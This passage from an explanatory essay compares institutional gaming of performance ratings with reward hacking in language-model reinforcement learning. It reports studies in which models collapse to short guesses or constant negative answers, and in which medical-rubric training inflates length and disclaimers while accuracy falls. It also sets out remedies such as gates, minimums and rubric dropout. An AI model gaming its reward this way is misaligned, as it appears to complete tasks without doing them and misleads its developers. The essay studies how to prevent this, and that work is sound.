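A low exemption rate doesn't show that doctors exempted the right patients. *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that doctors were slightly more likely to exempt patients who were older, poorer or had several illnesses. Exempted patients were also more likely to die in the following year. This could mean that doctors gave up on difficult patients, but we would expect the same pattern if they used the rules properly, since terminal illness was a valid reason for exemption. Several of the reviews concluded that some gaming took place, but we can't determine how much from the exemption rates alone.

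Bevan and Hood report that some hospitals controlled which patients counted toward the four-hour target for emergency departments by making patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them in time. While they queued, the ambulances couldn't answer other calls.

Until 2009, the *US News* ranking of American law schools counted the admission-test scores and college grades of full-time entrants only, so some schools moved applicants with weaker scores into part-time programmes. If a school admits 300 students and moves the 60 with the lowest scores, its published median becomes the score of roughly the 120th-best student instead of the 150th, even though it has admitted the same people. *US News* responded by counting part-time students too.

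A language model normally has fewer opportunities to do this, because the developer chooses the prompts and the judge scores every answer. It would gain one if the developer left some answers out of the calculation, such as those that ran out of space. Suppose a group of eight contains two right answers, four wrong ones and two unfinished ones that don't count. GRPO gives the right answers an advantage of +1.41, the wrong ones −0.71 and the unfinished ones zero. An unfinished answer then gets a higher advantage than a wrong one, so a model might learn to run out of space on hard problems.

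That is a prediction based on the arithmetic and what institutions did. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether models learn to avoid scored cases, and neither did Li and colleagues or Yuan and colleagues in their experiments with summed rewards.

### What medical rubrics left out

The evidence about missing goals is better. Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether training with the strong judge on medical questions had improved their model's answers. Three frontier models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubrics and once without.

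The three judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The same three had been the more reliable panel in the tests of judging errors, so careless judging doesn't explain the reversal. The table shows their average marks without the rubrics, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best).

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
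|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and the rubrics mostly measured completeness. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 rubric criteria by type. Criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that required an answer to be free of errors or other faults carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first type and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

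The imbalance makes sense because an expert can list the facts that a good answer about blood pressure should include, but not every way an answer might mislead or go off topic.

The easiest way to include more facts is to write more. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and conciseness, which the rubrics barely covered, fell the most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this kind of loss when a missing attribute competes with a scored one. Safety competes much less with completeness and hardly changed. The training also included a small penalty for drifting from the original model, a rough way to keep everything else unchanged, but at that strength it didn't keep the answers short.

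Scores for factual correctness fell, and longer answers contained more false claims. But when Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question, those that met more of the "contain this" criteria didn't have a higher share of false claims. The marking scheme counted errors rather than calculating a rate, with a 5 for one or two mistakes and a 3 for three or four. An answer three times as long would therefore get a lower mark even if each sentence were as reliable as before, though a patient who read the whole answer would still read more false claims.

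The instructions may also have widened the gap, because judges working without the rubrics were told to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. Many doctors would agree with that ranking, but no doctors took part in the comparison. There is strong evidence that the model gave up brevity for coverage, but weaker evidence that patients would be worse off.

These results also change how we should read the model's rising score on HealthBench, the outside medical test. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and 76.1% of their weight rewards including something. When the three judges compared answers to HealthBench questions without using a rubric, they gave the trained model 4.41 overall and the original 4.64. This loss was smaller than the one on the training rubrics' own questions, but that doesn't show that better-balanced rubrics would train a better model, because Mahmoud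 and colleagues tested the same trained model both times.

Training with a stronger judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. As scored by one of the three judges, training with the weak judge lowered the overall mark by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong judge.

### Whether more sub-scores help

A rater who discovers a neglected goal will usually want to measure it. At the eye clinic, adding a sub-score for follow-ups solves the problem if the rater measures follow-ups accurately and weights them correctly. If new patients have a weight of 1 and follow-ups a weight of w, the clinic maximizes its composite score by raising the new-patient figure to 5 ÷ w.

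| Weight on follow-ups | New patients | Follow-ups | Total value to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 20 | −40 | −20 |

The score now covers both goals, but the outcome still depends on the weight. With the correct weight of 1, the clinic stops where patients benefit most. With a weight of 0.5, patients are no better off than before the clinic changed anything, and with 0.25 they lose 20 points of value.

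Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that a score can rise with every attribute people care about and still rank a bad outcome highest, because it trades the attributes off at the wrong rates. That outcome can be the one people like least among all those in which no attribute can rise without another falling. One of their examples is a restaurant run by a machine whose score includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, the machine serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely. The theorem shows that such scores exist, but not how likely a designer is to choose one.

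New sub-scores also tend to be harder to measure than the original ones. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between "dials", which measure performance well, and "tin openers", which only suggest where to investigate. Waiting times are close to a dial, though hospitals can still manipulate them. A hospital's crude death rate is a tin opener, because it also depends on how ill patients were on arrival.

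A rater can therefore use a few good measures and leave much of the work unscored, or add many poor ones and reward the wrong things. Bevan and Hood cite Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of workers with several tasks to argue that both choices cause serious distortion. The QOF tried to cover a wide range of care with 150 indicators, but much of the care that Doran and colleagues followed had none.

Adding a measure can create a new omission. Death rates for individual surgeons, for example, cover an outcome that waiting times miss and that patients care about more. But only about 2% of patients die, so a surgeon who performs 100 operations a year can expect two deaths, and one more raises the rate by half. Bevan and Hood report anecdotal evidence that publishing the rates made surgeons reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain. Any they turn away are left out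 of the death rate, as exempted patients were left out of the count under the QOF.

The medical rubrics already contained sub-scores for some of the goals that suffered. Criteria that required the judge to verify an answer's accuracy carried 3.6% of the weight. The share of these criteria that answers met rose from 36.2% to 39.1%, even though the mark for factual correctness fell. Criteria for disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, carried 8.4%. The share met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain of any category, while the mark for safety fell slightly. A model can add a disclaimer to almost any answer, so this sub-score was easy to raise, and raising it did little for safety.

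Adding a sub-score is most likely to help when the neglected goal competes directly with a scored one and the rater can measure it well. Follow-up waits meet both conditions, since a hospital already knows when each patient is due. Answer length does too, because a program can count it exactly. But rewarding brevity by itself can backfire, as it did with the models that gave up on mathematics to write nine-token answers. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria against specific faults, but they haven't tried it.

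Goals that a rater can measure only roughly may be better left out of the score and monitored separately. For example, an unusual death rate can prompt an inspection of a hospital without lowering its star rating. Similarly, every few hundred training steps, a developer could have judges compare the trained model's answers with the original model's without using the rubric, and read the answers whenever the judges start to prefer the original model's.

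## Changing the formula: weights, means, minimums and gates

A rater who finds optimizers neglecting a goal can keep the same measurements and change how the formula combines them. Adjusting the weights is the mildest change. The rater could also replace the weighted sum with a geometric mean or the lowest sub-score, set a minimum for one goal, or add a gate, which gives credit for one sub-score only if another has reached a set level.

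Li and colleagues tested most of these remedies on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, again with an extra reward for either short or negative answers. The table shows the share of new mathematics problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts.

| Reward | 1.7B, short | 1.7B, negative | 4B, short | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
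| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Constraint | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

Only the gate came close to correctness alone in all four cases.

### Smaller weights for the easy goal

Changing the weights can change what institutions do, as it did when the government reduced how much vocational courses counted toward English schools' scores, but models respond less predictably.

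Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-7B one point for a correct answer and tried rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to difficult competition problems by no more than 1.3 percentage points, and a lower reward didn't always produce more of them. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. They conclude that when one goal is much easier than another, a model often maximizes the easy reward whatever the weights.

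Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on negative answers. At every weight, Qwen3-1.7B eventually gave negative answers almost 100% of the time, though smaller weights delayed this. It was right on 2–3% of single attempts, compared with 31% after training on correctness alone.

Qwen3-4B did not game the score when the reward for negative answers had a weight of 0.1 and the reward for correctness had a weight of 0.9. When brevity was rewarded instead of negative answers, with the same weights, the model did game the score, and its answers shrank to nine tokens. This may be because short guesses improved both sub-scores. Nine-token guesses were right about 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the untrained model and about 3% for a model that always gave a negative answer.

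Li and colleagues also calculated how small the auxiliary weight would have to be in their simple model, for two goals that no output can meet together. An easy output always earns the auxiliary weight, and a hard one earns the primary weight whenever it succeeds. If GRPO didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, the hard output would win whenever

auxiliary weight ÷ primary weight < success rate of hard outputs

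With the division, the largest safe ratio also depends on the starting policy.

| Success rate of hard outputs | Without the division | GRPO, starting with 85% hard outputs | GRPO, starting with 60% easy outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A ratio of 1 means that any auxiliary weight below the primary one is safe, and 0 means that even a weight a thousand times smaller fails. GRPO allows larger auxiliary weights than the simple rule when problems are easy but only smaller ones when they are hard, because normalization cancels the weights in groups with no right answer. When the success rate was below about 20%, no weight that Li and colleagues tried was safe from either starting point. Most training sets contain some problems that are this hard for the model.

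However, the calculation treats each problem separately, while a real policy learns from all of them at once. Progress on easier problems could outweigh the damage from harder ones, which may be why Qwen3-4B avoided the negative answers.

### Dunmore under a geometric mean and a minimum

Suppose the ministry replaces Dunmore's weighted sum with a weighted geometric mean:

composite = survival^0.5 × waiting^0.3 × satisfaction^0.2

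Dunmore can no longer ignore surgery, because a zero on any sub-score makes the whole composite zero.

If a goal already has *n* nurses, adding a small amount of nursing time raises its sub-score by a fraction equal to that amount divided by *n*, however many points each nurse adds. The composite rises in proportion to the goal's weight divided by *n*. Dunmore does best when weight divided by *n* is the same for all three goals, so it assigns nurses in proportion to the weights, with 5 in surgery, 3 in the emergency department and 2 on satisfaction. The sub-scores are 25, 30 and 40.

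The weights now work as shares of effort, which is closer to what raters usually mean by importance.

If the composite is instead the lowest of the three sub-scores, a nurse who works on a goal with a higher sub-score does not raise the composite. Dunmore therefore brings all three to the same level *s*, which takes *s* ÷ 5 nurses in surgery, *s* ÷ 10 in the emergency department and *s* ÷ 20 on satisfaction. These add up to ten nurses when *s* is 28.6.

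The last column shows what happens if surgery becomes much harder and each surgical nurse adds 1 point instead of 5.

| Aggregation rule | Nurses in surgery, emergency and satisfaction | Survival, waiting and satisfaction | The same, with harder surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0, 5, 5 | 0, 50, 100 | 0, 50, 100 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 5, 3, 2 | 25, 30, 40 | 5, 30, 40 |
| Minimum | 5.7, 2.9, 1.4 | 28.6, 28.6, 28.6 | 8.7, 8.7, 8.7 |

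With the geometric mean, Dunmore assigns five nurses to surgery no matter how little they achieve there. The minimum ignores the ministry's weights, so one very hard goal can take almost all the staff. When surgery is harder, Dunmore assigns 8.7 of the ten nurses to it, and the other two services get much worse.

Because both rules penalize neglect of a hard goal, they can also increase the reward for falsely reporting success on it. When surgery is hard, reporting one false survival point adds 0.5 to Dunmore's weighted sum but about 1.2 to its geometric mean.

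### The Human Development Index

The United Nations switched its Human Development Index from an ordinary mean to a geometric one in 2010. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the two formulas:

old index = (life expectancy + schooling + income) ÷ 3

new index = (life expectancy × schooling × income)^(1/3)

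Under the old formula, a gain in income could fully offset an equal loss in life expectancy at any level. The new formula makes this harder for a country where life expectancy is already low, but it also changes how much each improvement counts. Suppose a poor country scores 0.5 for life expectancy, 0.4 for schooling and 0.2 for income, while a rich one scores 0.9 on all three.

| Sub-score that rises by 0.01 | Old index, either country | New index, poor country | New index, rich country |
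|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | +0.0033 | +0.0023 | +0.0033 |
| Schooling | +0.0033 | +0.0028 | +0.0033 |
| Income | +0.0033 | +0.0056 | +0.0033 |

The same gain in life expectancy now adds less to the poor country's index than to the rich country's. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, criticized the real index for this. The new formula greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and Ravallion thought most users wouldn't notice. The formula also valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* points out that critics already thought the index valued longevity in poor countries too little, and that the 2010 changes lowered that value further.

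A geometric mean is also lower than an ordinary mean unless all the sub-scores are equal. The poor country in the example drops from 0.37 to 0.34 though nothing there has changed. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), from New York University's Development Research Institute, isolated this effect by applying the old and new rules to the same data. The new rule sharply lowered the scores of countries near the bottom, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

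Ravallion proposed an alternative to the Human Development Index with more sensible trade-offs. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that his index does have better trade-offs, but that the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings. The paper traces the trade-off problem in one index and the ranking problem in the other to particular assumptions, and shows how to build an index without them.

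This dispute is about what the index should value, so it isn't evidence of whether the new formula changed how governments behave. But it shows that a rater who adopts a geometric mean to prevent neglect may also set trade-offs between goals that nobody intended. These trade-offs differ most from the stated weights for the optimizers with the lowest scores, which is also where they are easiest to miss.

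### Why the minimum still led to guessing

When two rewards are each either 0 or 1, their geometric mean and their minimum are both 1 if the output meets both goals and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues' test of the minimum therefore also applies to the geometric mean.

Qwen3-4B's answers shrank to nine tokens under both the plain sum and the minimum, even though the minimum gives no credit for short, wrong answers and so should discourage guessing.

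A short guess is sometimes right and earns the reward, while a long answer earns nothing even if it is right. Before training, 1.1% of Qwen3-4B's answers were short, and 0.3% of all its answers were both short and right, so about a quarter of its short answers earned the reward. Training made answers shorter because length was the most obvious difference between the answers that earned the reward and those that didn't.

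A short worked solution would have earned the reward more often than a guess. The model trained on the minimum was both right and brief 20.5% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the model trained with the gate. But solutions of the usual length earned the reward less often than guesses. Even a model trained on correctness alone was both right and brief only 11.8% of the time. Under the minimum, the model apparently went from long solutions to guesses without learning to write the short solutions in between.

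Using the minimum also gives the model nothing to learn from in many groups. If every problem were equally hard, only about 2% of groups of eight answers at the start of training would have contained one that was both right and short, while about 33% would have contained a right answer of any length.

This problem is clearer with negative answers, because no output could earn any reward on the roughly 95% of problems whose correct answers weren't negative. Qwen3-1.7B learned from the rest and solved 39% of new problems within four attempts. Qwen3-4B learned to give negative answers three quarters of the time and solved 5%.

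The two Llama models did better when the reward was the lower of the correctness and brevity scores. They were right on 55–62% of attempts, probably because their short, honest attempts earned the reward often enough to compete with guesses.

### Constraints that adjust the weight

Instead of fixing the weight on an easy goal, a designer can state how often the model should meet it and let the weight adjust. Li and colleagues adapted such a method from Moskovitz and colleagues (2024). The reward was correctness plus the auxiliary reward times a weight, which began at 0.5 and changed after every step:

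new weight = old weight + 0.05 × (0.5 − share of outputs that earned the auxiliary reward)

The weight on brevity rises when fewer than half of the outputs are short and falls when more than half are, but it can't go below zero. Once the model is brief often enough, the weight should reach zero, leaving only correctness to improve.

In practice, the weight on brevity fell too late to prevent collapse. It rises by about 0.025 per step when almost no answers are short, so after 20 steps brevity counts as much as correctness. It falls at the same rate when every answer is short. Li and colleagues report that the weight reached zero within about 20 steps of the share of short answers passing one half, and that training then continued on correctness alone. Even so, by the end Qwen3-4B was still writing nine-token answers and solving only 22% of problems within four attempts.

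The constraint also protected brevity, which was easy to achieve, when it should have protected correctness. A minimum level of correctness would make more sense, but Li and colleagues didn't test one. It might not help on hard problems, because raising the weight on correctness has no effect when every answer in a group is wrong.

Their constraint did work better on the Llama models with the brevity reward, keeping accuracy above 60%. The length penalty in LACONIC, another constraint that adjusts during training, also worked.

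Li and colleagues also tried constraining the policy itself, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. A small penalty didn't prevent the collapse to short or negative answers. A penalty a hundred times larger did, but Qwen3-4B then learned almost nothing and was right on about 5% of attempts, the same as before training. A penalty in between might have worked better.

### A safety rule for American hospitals

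Suppose the ministry returns to the weighted sum but adds a gate, so that waiting and satisfaction count only if survival reaches 25 points. Dunmore would assign five nurses to surgery to pass the gate and the other five to satisfaction, where they add the most points. Survival would rise from 0 to 25, but waiting would fall from 50 to 0. The gate protects survival only up to the cut-off and doesn't protect waiting.

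Similarly, a few key targets decided most of the result in English hospital ratings. CMS, the American agency that rates nursing homes, added a milder rule to its hospital ratings in 2026.

CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026) explains how the agency combines 52 measures into five groups. Mortality, safety, readmissions and patient experience each have a weight of 22%, and timely and effective care has 12%. CMS then sorts hospitals by their total into five clusters, which become the star grades. Because the total is a weighted sum, a hospital in the worst quarter for safety could still earn five stars. The new rule limits hospitals in that quarter to four stars if they have at least three safety measures.

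The cap affected 15 of the 3,203 hospitals that CMS rated, or 0.5%. Without it, 400 hospitals would have received five stars instead of 385, so fewer than 4% of those 400 were in the worst quarter for safety. The cap corrected a few misleading ratings, but it gave three-star hospitals no new reason to become safer.

A stronger rule is due in 2027, when any hospital in the bottom quarter for safety will lose a star unless it has only one. Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026* reports that CMS tested both versions on 2024 data for 2,847 hospitals. The cap would have lowered 14 ratings, and the one-star reduction would have lowered 459. In July 2026, CMS (2026) proposed emphasizing safety in the ratings, so the details may still change.

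Neither version applies to hospitals with fewer than three safety measures. In 2026 there were 844 such hospitals, about a quarter of all rated hospitals, and most were small. CMS says that hospitals generally can't choose which measures to report, so they probably can't use this exemption to avoid the rule. But the gate doesn't cover many hospitals whose safety is hardest to measure.

The rule also creates a new cut-off. From 2027, a hospital just inside the worst quarter could gain a whole star from a small improvement in its safety score. Because the cut-off is relative, another hospital may then take its place in the worst quarter and lose a star without becoming less safe. CMS planned to publish the first ratings under the cap in May 2026, so it is too early to tell how hospitals will respond.

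### Length points for correct answers only

Gates have worked better in training. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with DeepSeek-R1-7B but gave the length point only to correct answers. They tested this with both GRPO and GDPO, their method that rescales each reward separately.

| Training | Accuracy, hardest set | Overlong answers, hardest set | Accuracy, easier set | Overlong answers, easier set |
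|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 82.9% | 57.2% |
| GRPO, length point for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 83.8% | 0.6% |
| GRPO, for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% | 82.9% | 8.6% |
| GDPO, length point for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% | 84.0% | 0.3% |
| GDPO, for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% | 85.9% | 3.8% |

Only GDPO with the gate left the model more accurate on the hardest of the five problem sets than before training. More answers ran over the limit with the gate than without it, but far fewer than before training. With GRPO, the gate raised accuracy only on the hardest set. That set has 30 problems, so GDPO's lead of 4.4 percentage points over GRPO there amounts to little more than one problem.

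The gate also made the weights work as intended. With it in place, the share of overlong answers rose steadily as Liu and colleagues lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.25. When a model can't earn the easy reward without doing the hard task, the weight can control how much brevity counts among correct answers.

Some auxiliary rewards don't need a gate. Liu and colleagues also trained the model to write programs, rewarding it for the share of tests passed and, if all tests passed, for brevity. They then added a point for any program that ran without errors, even if it gave the wrong output. Under GDPO, the share of programs with errors fell on all four test sets, in one case from 13.2% to 2.5%. The share of tests passed fell by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. A program that crashes usually fails its tests, so the two goals mostly support each other.

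### How Li and colleagues' gate works

Li and colleagues call their method Trust-Anchored Gating. It multiplies the auxiliary credit by the reward the designer trusts most:

reward = trusted reward × (1 + λ × auxiliary reward) ÷ (1 + λ)

The constant λ sets how much the auxiliary goal counts. The main experiments use λ = 1, and the possible rewards at that value compare with those of the other rules as follows.

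| Answer | Average of the two rewards | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong but short | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Right but long | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right and short | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gate gives no credit for a short wrong answer, whereas the average gives some. It also gives half credit for a long correct answer, unlike the minimum, so a model that can't yet be both correct and brief still learns to be correct.

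Li and colleagues proved that, in their simple model, the gate reverses the earlier result that easy outputs always win. A wrong answer gets the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never above zero, no matter how short it is. As long as hard outputs sometimes succeed and not every output meets both goals, the hard output eventually dominates from any starting policy and for any λ above zero. This can take a very long time if hard outputs rarely succeed or if the easy output nearly always meets both goals. In one such case, the calculation took 1.2 million updates.

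When trained with the brevity point, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 63.4% when trained on correctness alone, and its answers were 44% shorter. In the four programming tests, the gated models scored within 0.03 of models trained on correctness alone. Qwen3-30B was right on 66% of attempts with the gate and the brevity point, compared with 58% with the plain sum and 71% with correctness alone. Llama models lost more, falling from 77% to 66% and 63%, although their answers became much shorter.

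The choice of λ mattered little. When Li and colleagues varied it from 0.25 to 4 on Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy stayed between 25% and 28%, compared with 31% for correctness alone and 12% for the plain sum.

A gate doesn't stop a model from extending a rewarded behavior to answers that get no reward. With λ at 1, 55% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were short, but only 16% were both short and right. The other 39% were short and wrong, even though such answers never got a reward. The model had learned to be brief on problems it could solve, and it was apparently brief on harder ones too.

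The gate also does little to protect accuracy when the model starts with low accuracy. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on problems it initially got right about 6% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 17.9% with the gate and 17.2% with the plain sum, compared with 20.1% with correctness alone.

### Choosing the reward to trust

A gate works only if the designer picks the right goal to protect. Developers usually know that correctness matters more than brevity, but Li and colleagues propose a way to choose automatically. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved from the original, and trust the reward that moved the model least.

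The measurement uses text written by the trained copy:

drift = average of log(probability under the trained copy ÷ probability under the original), per token

If the copy has learned a trick that the original almost never used, its outputs are very unlikely under the original, so the drift is large. On Qwen3-1.7B, training for brevity produced a drift of 3.47, compared with 0.29 for correctness. The automatic choice was correctness in every test.

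Using text from the original model instead can give the wrong answer, because that text seldom contains the new trick. On that text, Qwen3-4B drifted less when trained for brevity (0.15) than when trained for correctness (0.68), so the procedure would have treated brevity as the more trustworthy goal.

A reward can have low drift without being important, however. In Li and colleagues' simple model, the drift after full training is the negative logarithm of the initial share of the winning kind of output. If 90% of outputs already use the right format and 5% are worked solutions, the drift is 0.11 for format and 3.0 for correctness. The procedure would favor format because the model hardly has to change to earn that reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the designers' true goal.

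Even with the right goal, the gate depends on how well the judge measures it. If a judge wrongly accepts a short answer as correct, the answer's reward rises from 0.5 to 1 under the average of the two rewards, but from 0 to 1 under the gate, because the answer also gains the credit for brevity that the gate had withheld. Li and colleagues used strong checks, comparing mathematics answers with known solutions and running programs against tests, but they cite evidence that models can learn to exploit tests too.

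Dunmore faces the same temptation. If the ministry raises the gate to 50 survival points, Dunmore can pass honestly only by putting all ten nurses in surgery, which gives it a score of 25. By falsely reporting 50 survival points, it could assign the nurses elsewhere and score 60, a gain of 35. The same lie would add only 25 points to the ungated weighted sum. A ministry that gates its rating on survival therefore has more reason to check the survival figures.

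Li and colleagues' method also assumes that one goal has priority over all the others. If a developer cares equally about correctness and safety, gating safety on correctness gives no credit for a safe refusal to a question the model can't answer. Gating correctness on safety gives part of the reward to a harmless but useless answer, so the model could again learn to meet only the easier goal.

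## Hidden, random and changing weights

Dunmore could plan around the weighted sum, the geometric mean and the gate because it knew each formula. The ministry could instead keep the formula secret or draw the weights at random. A hospital that can't tell which sub-score will count has a reason to work on all of them. *Targets, inspections, and transparency* (Bevan and Hood, 2004) compares this to an exam with unseen questions, where the safest preparation is to study the whole syllabus.

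### A lottery over sub-scores

Suppose the ministry measures all three of Dunmore's sub-scores but pays for only one, which it draws after the year ends. The chances are 50% for survival, 30% for waiting and 20% for satisfaction. Dunmore's average payment is the same as under the weighted sum. A manager who cares only about the average would again put no nurses in surgery, even though Dunmore would then earn nothing half the time. A manager who dislikes risk would plan differently.

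| Manager's attitude to risk | Nurses in surgery, emergency and satisfaction | Survival, waiting and satisfaction | Average points paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the average | 0, 5, 5 | 0, 50, 100 | 35 |
| Values every doubling of pay equally | 5, 3, 2 | 25, 30, 40 | 29.5 |
| Cares only about the worst case | 5.7, 2.9, 1.4 | 28.6, 28.6, 28.6 | 28.6 |

These are the same staffing plans that Dunmore chose under the weighted sum, the geometric mean and the minimum. The match with the geometric mean is exact because a manager who values every doubling of pay equally maximizes the average logarithm of pay, which here is the logarithm of the weighted geometric mean. The geometric-mean plan doesn't depend on how hard surgery is, so the ministry wouldn't need to know which work was easy.

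Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) analyse this advantage in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. In their model, a worker has two tasks, and only the worker knows which takes less effort. A worker who knows the pay rates has a reason to concentrate on the easier task, and the employer can't correct the rates without knowing which task that is. An opaque scheme leaves a risk-averse worker unsure which task will pay more, which reduces gaming. In some settings, opaque schemes do better than transparent ones and eliminate all the loss caused by the worker's private knowledge.

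But opaque schemes expose the worker to more risk. Suppose luck shifts each of Dunmore's sub-scores independently, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Under the weighted sum, some of the luck cancels out, so the composite has a standard deviation of only 3.7 points. Under the lottery, pay depends on a single sub-score, so the standard deviation is at least 6. A manager who dislikes risk will want higher pay in return. The lottery is therefore most attractive when the ministry badly needs balanced effort and can measure each goal accurately, but it achieves nothing if the manager doesn't mind risk.

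### NHS ratings with undisclosed criteria

The English NHS tried partial secrecy in the first two years of its star ratings. Managers knew the government's priorities and key targets, but they learned exactly how it would assess them only about a week before publication. The Commission for Health Improvement then took over the ratings and, in response to demands for greater transparency, published a list of targets during the year they covered. Some people wanted the full formula before each financial year began.

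Bevan and Hood thought this would go too far. They compared it to labelling every speed camera with its operating hours and the speed that triggers it. They proposed making the weights unpredictable. Their example was a Soviet factory, probably apocryphal, that made only enormous nails because its target was set in tonnes. The manager would have had less reason to do this if the rater might have counted the nails instead of weighing them.

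In their 2006 article, Bevan and Hood argued that raters should explain the process in advance and disclose the details afterwards, as in a lottery, where players can know how the draw works but not which numbers will come up. They had also warned that too much randomness makes managers fatalistic, and that announced inspections can usefully prompt an organisation to examine itself.

They suspected that openness had made gaming worse, but they didn't compare the two years of secrecy with the years that followed. The comparison might not have shown much, because managers knew the key targets throughout, and those targets determined most of the rating. Hiding the weights also doesn't make records harder to falsify.

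### Removing rubric criteria at random

A policy trained with GRPO resembles the manager who cares only about the average score. Training makes an output more likely if it scores well on average, and doesn't penalize it for scoring unpredictably. If so, random weights should have much the same effect as fixed weights equal to their averages.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with rubrics and tested removing a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The medical rubrics had about 30 criteria each. The researchers always kept at least three criteria and calculated the reward from those that remained. They scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the same criteria, since comparing scores based on different criteria would have meant little.

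GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, it and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to questions from outside tests. When the largest model trained on full medical rubrics, its score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising. Removing criteria generally slowed the fall. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores between steps 400 and 600.

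| Parameters and field | Full rubric | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Nearly every figure comes from a single run. The larger gains in science are more convincing, but the gains in medicine could be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run that left out half the criteria, it scored 23.1% instead of 26.2%, no better than the run with the full rubric.

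Stopping early would have helped more than removing criteria. The largest model peaked at 67.5% in science with the full rubric, compared with the 57.4% it averaged late in training with half the criteria removed. However, a developer needs a good judge to find the peak, and the stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

Removing 60% of the medical criteria lowered the largest model's score to 27.7%, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. A simplified version of another method, which gives more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ, scored 27.0%.

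Yang and colleagues' own mathematics supports the idea that a policy responds to average weights. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, randomly removing a share *f* of the criteria multiplies each answer's average advantage by 1 − *f*, which doesn't change the order of the answers. Removal does add noise, and the amount depends on how many criteria an answer's advantage comes from. Suppose two answers each have an advantage of 4 points, the first from a single four-point criterion and the second from four one-point criteria. If each criterion independently has an even chance of removal, both advantages average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second.

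This noise may slow the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion, although Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. In the economic argument, by contrast, a manager foresees the risk and chooses a balanced plan to avoid it.

Random removal works less well when criteria overlap. Several criteria in one medical rubric required, in different words, the ages at which children get a common elbow injury. If three criteria require the same information and each has an even chance of removal, random removal drops all three only one time in eight. Removing similar criteria together raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

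### Random removal with only two or three rewards

Li and colleagues tried random removal on their mathematics rewards. For each group of answers, they dropped the auxiliary reward with probability one half and always kept the correctness reward. The table shows single-attempt accuracy.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B, short | Qwen3-1.7B, negative | Qwen3-4B, short | Qwen3-4B, negative |
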